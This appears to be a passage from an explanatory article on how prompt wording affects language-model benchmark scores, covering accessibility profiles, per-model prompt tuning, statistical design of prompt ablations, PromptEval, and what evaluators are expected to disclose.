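If rewording a prompt flips many individual answers but leaves the total the same, the average hides a change that users care about. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) therefore measures each question's accessibility, the share of equivalent wordings for which the model succeeds. A model's accessibility profile shows how these shares are distributed over a whole benchmark.

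They first checked whether wording caused the flips. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks five times in each of seven wordings. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers differed in correctness more often between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of comparisons between repeats and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. So random variation accounts for some, but not most, of the flips in this case.

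Two measures follow from the profile. If a question has accessibility *a*, and someone tries *k* randomly chosen wordings, then:

Access@k = average over questions of 1 − (1 − a)^k

Reliable@k = average over questions of a^k

Access@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that they all do. Two invented models with the same mean show how far these can diverge:

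| Model | Mean | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C answers half of the questions in every wording and the rest in none | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| D answers every question in half of its wordings | 50% | 97% | 3% |

Model D is better if software can check each answer and try again, but model C is better if nobody will notice a mistake. The treasurer might prefer D if she can compare the totals herself and reword her request when they don't add up. If the chatbot's report goes straight to the auditor, she needs C.

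Real models differ less than this, but in the same way. On BFCL, a test of calling software tools, GPT-5.4 Mini and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had nearly equal mean scores, but GPT-5.4 Mini led by 9.6 points on Reliable@5 and trailed by 6.8 on Access@5. Among 118 pairs of models whose mean scores were within 2 points of each other, 53% ranked in opposite orders on the two measures.

Some of these reversals follow from the arithmetic. With two attempts, Access@2 and Reliable@2 add up to twice the mean, so if two models have the same mean, the one that scores higher on one measure must score lower on the other. The size of the gaps is more informative than the number of reversals. Only 11 of the 118 pairs differed by more than 2 points on both measures, and in 8 of those pairs both differences were statistically clear. The choice of measure therefore matters mainly for a few closely matched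 models.

The profile can also show changes that accuracy doesn't reflect. When Faghih and colleagues switched on built-in reasoning in six Qwen3 models, accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 3.0 points, but the share of questions answered correctly in every tested wording fell by 10.9 points. On GSM8K, that share rose by more than accuracy did in all six models. Adding worked examples or ordered steps to a prompt might likewise make a model more or less dependable without changing its average score much, and an ablation with a single wording would not detect the change.

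## How to test and report the effect of a prompt

The choice of prompts to test depends on what the treasurer wants to know. That might be how well a chatbot matches receipts when ordinary treasurers ask it to, how well it could do with a very good prompt, or which of two chatbots to pay for.

| Question | Prompts to test | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model do in ordinary use? | A sample of prompts that real users wrote, gaps included | The mean and the low end of the scores |
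| How well can it do? | The best prompt found by tuning on other tasks | The score on new tasks, and the effort spent on tuning |
| Which model is better? | One standard prompt, or one tuned for each model with equal effort | The difference between the models, with its uncertainty |

If ten treasurers write prompts and six forget the sports hall, an evaluator who corrects those six is no longer measuring ordinary use. METR's rule that evaluators should repair ambiguous instructions applies to the second question, how well the model can do, where the aim is to avoid underestimating it. The answer to that question also depends on who is prompting. A treasurer with a free evening can't get as much from a model as a software company that tests hundreds of prompts. AISI uses elicitation to represent malicious users who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources.

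### One standard prompt or one for each model

Using the same prompt for every model takes little work and is easy to reproduce, and it stops evaluators from putting more effort into the prompt for a favourite model. It also suits a company that wants to swap models without rewriting the software around them. But as the experiments with layouts showed, a shared prompt can still give some models an advantage.

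AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union wrote the main guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends scoring every model's answers the same way. Whether the prompts should also be the same depends on the goal, because testing a model with a prompt that works badly on it shows little about what the model could do with a better one.

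Companies often choose a model first and then tune a prompt for it. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tuning a prompt for each model before choosing would change the choice. The researchers, mostly from the software company SAP, compared five models from 2024, whose names they withheld, on three public datasets and five internal ones, with tasks such as extracting data from delivery notes. GPT-4o repeatedly criticised and rewrote each model's instructions, and a new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher on validation examples.

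The model rankings before and after tuning had an average Kendall's tau of 0.23, so only about 62% of model pairs kept their order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. An open model with 8 billion parameters rose to first place on GSM8K. The order hardly changed for sorting user queries into three categories (tau 0.95), but for consultancy questions more pairs reversed than kept their order (tau −0.40).

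The choice of model probably depends less on tuning than these numbers suggest. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance, and with five models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers tau by 0.2. They tested no reasoning models. Some of the improvement also came from fixing basic failures, such as one model returning "null" for data it should have extracted.

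Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with HELM, an established benchmarking framework, in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*. They ran six models on seven benchmarks, three general and four medical.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 60.5% |
| The same instruction in a different layout | 61.4% |
| That layout with a request to reason | 66.2% |
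| Automatically tuned prompts | 66.3% |

The paper gets its headline gain of 6 points by comparing HELM's prompt with whichever method scored highest for each model. Choosing methods by their test scores inflates the gain, but only slightly here, because giving every model the same request to reason adds 5.7 points.

Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. One was MedCalc-Bench, where models calculate values from patient notes. With HELM's prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0%. When both were asked to reason, they scored 34.2% and 35.3%, which eliminated o3 Mini's 13-point lead and left a difference within the margin of error. o3 Mini is a reasoning model and was already reasoning without the request, so HELM's prompt lowered only Claude's score. A better standard prompt would have fixed this comparison without tuning for individual models.

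A standard prompt should therefore at least define the task and the answer format, and let every model reason. If evaluators also tune prompts, they should put equal effort into each model, using the same number of tuning tasks, candidate prompts, model calls and hours of human attention. Researchers testing a new method of their own should put the same effort into the rival method. Reporting the standard and tuned scores side by side takes little extra work and shows how much tuning changed the results.

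Prompt tuning can target consistency as well as accuracy. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) scored candidate prompts by giving equal weight to accuracy and to how rarely a paraphrase changed the model's answer. This reduced the number of changed answers but sometimes lowered accuracy modestly. A treasurer who sends the model's report to an auditor without reading it might accept the lower accuracy.

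### A full test of the treasurer's prompt

Suppose researchers want to know which of the treasurer's four parts are worth writing. Purpose, background, worked example and steps can each be present or absent, which makes 16 prompts. The researchers prepare 200 tasks, each with the receipts, statement and conventions of a different club, and plant known discrepancies in them. Three runs of every prompt on every task come to:

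16 prompts × 200 tasks × 3 runs = 9,600 runs

The conventions should vary between clubs, because if every club ignored short bank delays, a model that always ignored them would seem not to need the background. Software can then compare each report with the answer key and pass it only if it lists every discrepancy and no false ones. It should also count each kind of discrepancy separately, because mentioning the auditor might only help the model find bills that were paid twice.

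Each part is present in eight prompts and absent from the other eight, so all 9,600 runs provide evidence about all four parts. They are not 9,600 independent pieces of evidence, though, because 48 runs share each task. For the background, say, researchers should average a task's 24 runs with the background and its 24 runs without it, and take the difference. The 200 differences are the data:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √200

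The standard error measures how much the average gain would typically change if the researchers drew a new set of 200 tasks. If the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is about 2.1 points.

**Separate tasks for tuning.** The researchers need separate tasks for improving their prompts before the test. If they try 20 equally good prompts whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. The International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, then 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Those percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of items matters more. Sixty extra clubs might be enough to tune the treasurer's prompt.

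Each of the three runs can use a different wording of the same prompt parts, which tests three wordings without adding runs. However, researchers then can't tell whether an answer changed because of the wording or by chance. They can estimate the chance variation by repeating one wording on a few dozen tasks.

**Placebos.** To test for the effect of length, the researchers can replace one part of the complete prompt at a time with irrelevant text of the same length and layout. For example, a five-item list of the club's fixtures could replace the five steps. Testing four such prompts adds 2,400 runs. The replacement must contain no clues, so a paragraph about how the sports hall sends its bills would spoil the comparison.

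**Interactions.** The background and the steps both mention combined payments, so their benefits will probably overlap. The interaction measures this overlap using the average scores with both parts, with each part alone, and with neither. If the errors in these four averages are independent and of similar size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of either part's average effect, so measuring the interaction as precisely would take four times as many tasks.

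Four parts have 15 possible effects, counting each part alone and every combination. If none of these effects were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95^15). Researchers should choose one or two main predictions before they start and treat the rest as exploratory, or use a correction such as Holm's. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 15, the next with 5% divided by 14, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them.

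The researchers should also run the 16 prompts in random order over the same days. A provider can change how it serves a model without notice, and such a change could otherwise affect some prompts more than others. If they find a bug halfway through, they should fix it and rerun every condition, because repairing failures only in the complete prompt would artificially raise its score relative to the others.

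A treasurer who only wants to know whether the complete prompt works better than the bare one can test those two and skip the other 14.

### Working out one paired result

In the simplest version, both prompts run once on the same 200 tasks. Suppose the results are:

| | Complete prompt passes | Complete prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt passes | 96 | 14 |
| Bare prompt fails | 30 | 60 |

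The bare prompt passes 110 tasks and the complete prompt 126. The complete prompt gained 30 tasks and lost 14:

difference = (30 − 14) / 200 = 8 points

standard error = √(30 + 14 − (30 − 14)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 3.3 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 1.6 to 14.4 points. The complete prompt probably helps, but the gain could be trivial or very large. McNemar's test uses only the 44 tasks whose result changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would occur about 2.3% of the time.

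Treating the two scores as if they came from different tasks would give a standard error of 4.9 points, and the 8-point gain would no longer be significant. Pairing lowers the standard error because the 156 tasks with the same result under both prompts add no noise to the difference.

Some of the 44 changes would have happened even with an identical prompt, since a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Averaging three runs per task reduces this noise but can't make up for having too few tasks. With results this variable, an experiment that runs each task once per prompt needs about 1,070 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points.

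For larger designs, the US standards agency NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, which are regressions that estimate the chance of a correct answer while allowing for some questions being harder than others. They can also estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, which would help when tasks, wordings and runs all vary. NIST tested the method on results from 22 models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

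### Estimating many prompts from a few runs

Five wordings of each of the 16 prompts would make 80 prompts, and running each of them once on 200 tasks would take 16,000 runs. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval to estimate all the scores from a small share of the runs. It adapts a method from school testing, where examiners can compare pupils who answered different questions if they know how hard each question was. In its simplest form:

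P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the quality of the prompt and β is the difficulty of the task. A prompt with θ = 1 succeeds 73% of the time on a task with β = 0, and 27% of the time on one with β = 2.

The method first chooses prompt-task pairs so that each prompt and each task appears about equally often. It runs those pairs, finds the values of θ and β that best fit the results, and uses them to predict the results of the remaining pairs. Each prompt's estimated score combines its observed and predicted results. On MMLU, the method accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompt templates with only as many runs as two ordinary evaluations, or 2% of the runs needed to test every pair.

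Maia Polo and colleagues suggest treating the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could get, and the 5th percentile as the low end for a user who doesn't know how to write prompts. Whether the 5th percentile represents that user depends on which prompts are in the pool. If all 100 contain the fact about the sports hall, the 5th percentile doesn't show how well the model would do for a treasurer who forgot to mention it.

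The simplest form of PromptEval also assumes that a better prompt is better on every task. A sentence about combined payments helps only on tasks that include one, so the predictions for individual tasks would be wrong even if the average were accurate. More elaborate versions let θ depend on features of the prompt. Researchers could record which of the four parts each prompt contains and estimate each part's effect, though they would need extra terms for overlaps. PromptEval would suit a first pass over many wordings, followed by full runs of the few prompts that matter.

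### Why the prompt has to be published

*Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) describes a PayPal system of the same name that reads about a planned change to a product or policy and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn tested a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B on the same cases with two prompts. It scored 0% with a generic prompt and 73% with the one the system normally uses.

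The test had only 11 cases, so 73% means eight correct answers. The 0% was largely a formatting failure, because with the generic prompt models recommended actions such as "rollback" that were not among the five. The difference between the scores is therefore weak evidence about the model's judgement, but a reader who saw either score without its prompt could not know that.

A second, more informative experiment used 50 cases to compare the normal prompt with a version that also defined the five actions and discouraged hedging.

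| Model | Normal prompt | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | 62% | 78% |

With the normal prompt, the open model significantly outperformed all three commercial ones. When the prompt included the definitions, Khedar and colleagues found no significant difference between the open model and any of the commercial ones, although 50 cases are too few to show that the models are equally good. One of the researchers also used Claude Opus 4.8 to help decide the correct answers, which may have favoured that model.

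The prompt never explained what "segment" meant, which readers could notice if they had the prompt. Anyone who saw only the first column would conclude that a small fine-tuned model has better judgement than the strongest commercial models.

### What evaluators are expected to disclose

Several organisations have written down what evaluators should record, but most of these documents are voluntary and some are still drafts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The International Network was still linking to that initial draft in July. A separate draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. It concerns uplift, meaning how much AI improves what people can do. ("SI", for "super intelligence",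 is the US government's current term for AI.)

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers model evaluations. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard that began with tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for AI developers to describe their elicitation methods. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared file format for results of any kind and a public database that covered 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026.

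| Source | What it expects |
|---|---|
| METR, example guidelines, 2024 | An explanation of each test run that fell short, and a declaration that the evaluators know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically |
| AISI, elicitation protocol | A suitable baseline, a pilot study, no leakage of test data, and a record of negative as well as positive results |
| NIST, AI 800-2, 2026 draft | A statement of what the test measures and how people will use it, uncertainty estimates, and claims limited to what the test covers |
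| International Network, 2026 guidance | A log of every change to the prompt, with the reason and the effect, plus the final templates, settings and full transcripts |
| EU code of practice | Evidence that an evaluation is internally valid, applies outside the test and is reproducible |
| Batzner and colleagues, shared format | The model, its settings and how the metric works, with prompts in an optional file |

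The entry for NIST's draft is based on Smith's (2026) summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, and the entry for the EU code is based on a footnote in the International Network's guidance.

METR's guidelines contain two ideas that the others could adopt. Ideally, a second team should try to beat the reported score, to test whether the evaluators tried hard enough. If a model does much better on the tuning tasks than on the test, the evaluators should suspect that they fitted the prompt too closely to those tuning tasks.

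Readers can't check a prompt that is kept on file but not published. AISI designed its protocol partly to share results among its own staff, and an evaluator could follow the International Network's advice on logging without publishing any of the logs. *Every Eval Ever* makes its prompt file optional because Batzner and colleagues wanted to include old results with missing details. Their format marks an unknown setting as missing instead of filling in a default. They point out that LLaMA 65B has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses, and a table of scores alone would not show that.

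Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to keep test materials private, though these don't apply to a test of bookkeeping prompts. Published test questions can end up in training data, so evaluators can publish the template with one sample question and withhold the rest. A prompt that brings out a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it, so they can show the prompt and transcripts to an independent reviewer instead of publishing them.

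### A reporting checklist

- **Question:** whether the test concerns ordinary use, best performance or a comparison of models, and which result the researchers predicted.
- **Prompts:** the exact text of every condition, including standing instructions, examples and placebos, and the order of any messages.
- **Model and harness:** the version, provider, dates, reasoning effort, temperature, token limits and tools.
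- **Tuning:** how many prompts the researchers tried, on which tasks, and how much effort each model or method received.
- **Tasks:** where they came from, how many there were, and which ones the researchers excluded and why.
- **Scoring:** the rule or the judge's prompt, and the share of answers that the software could not read.
- **Results:** the score for each condition, tasks gained and lost, the confidence interval, and the spread across wordings and repeated runs.
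- **Cost:** the tokens, time and money that each condition used.
- **Records:** the outcome of every run, with transcripts where it is safe to share them.
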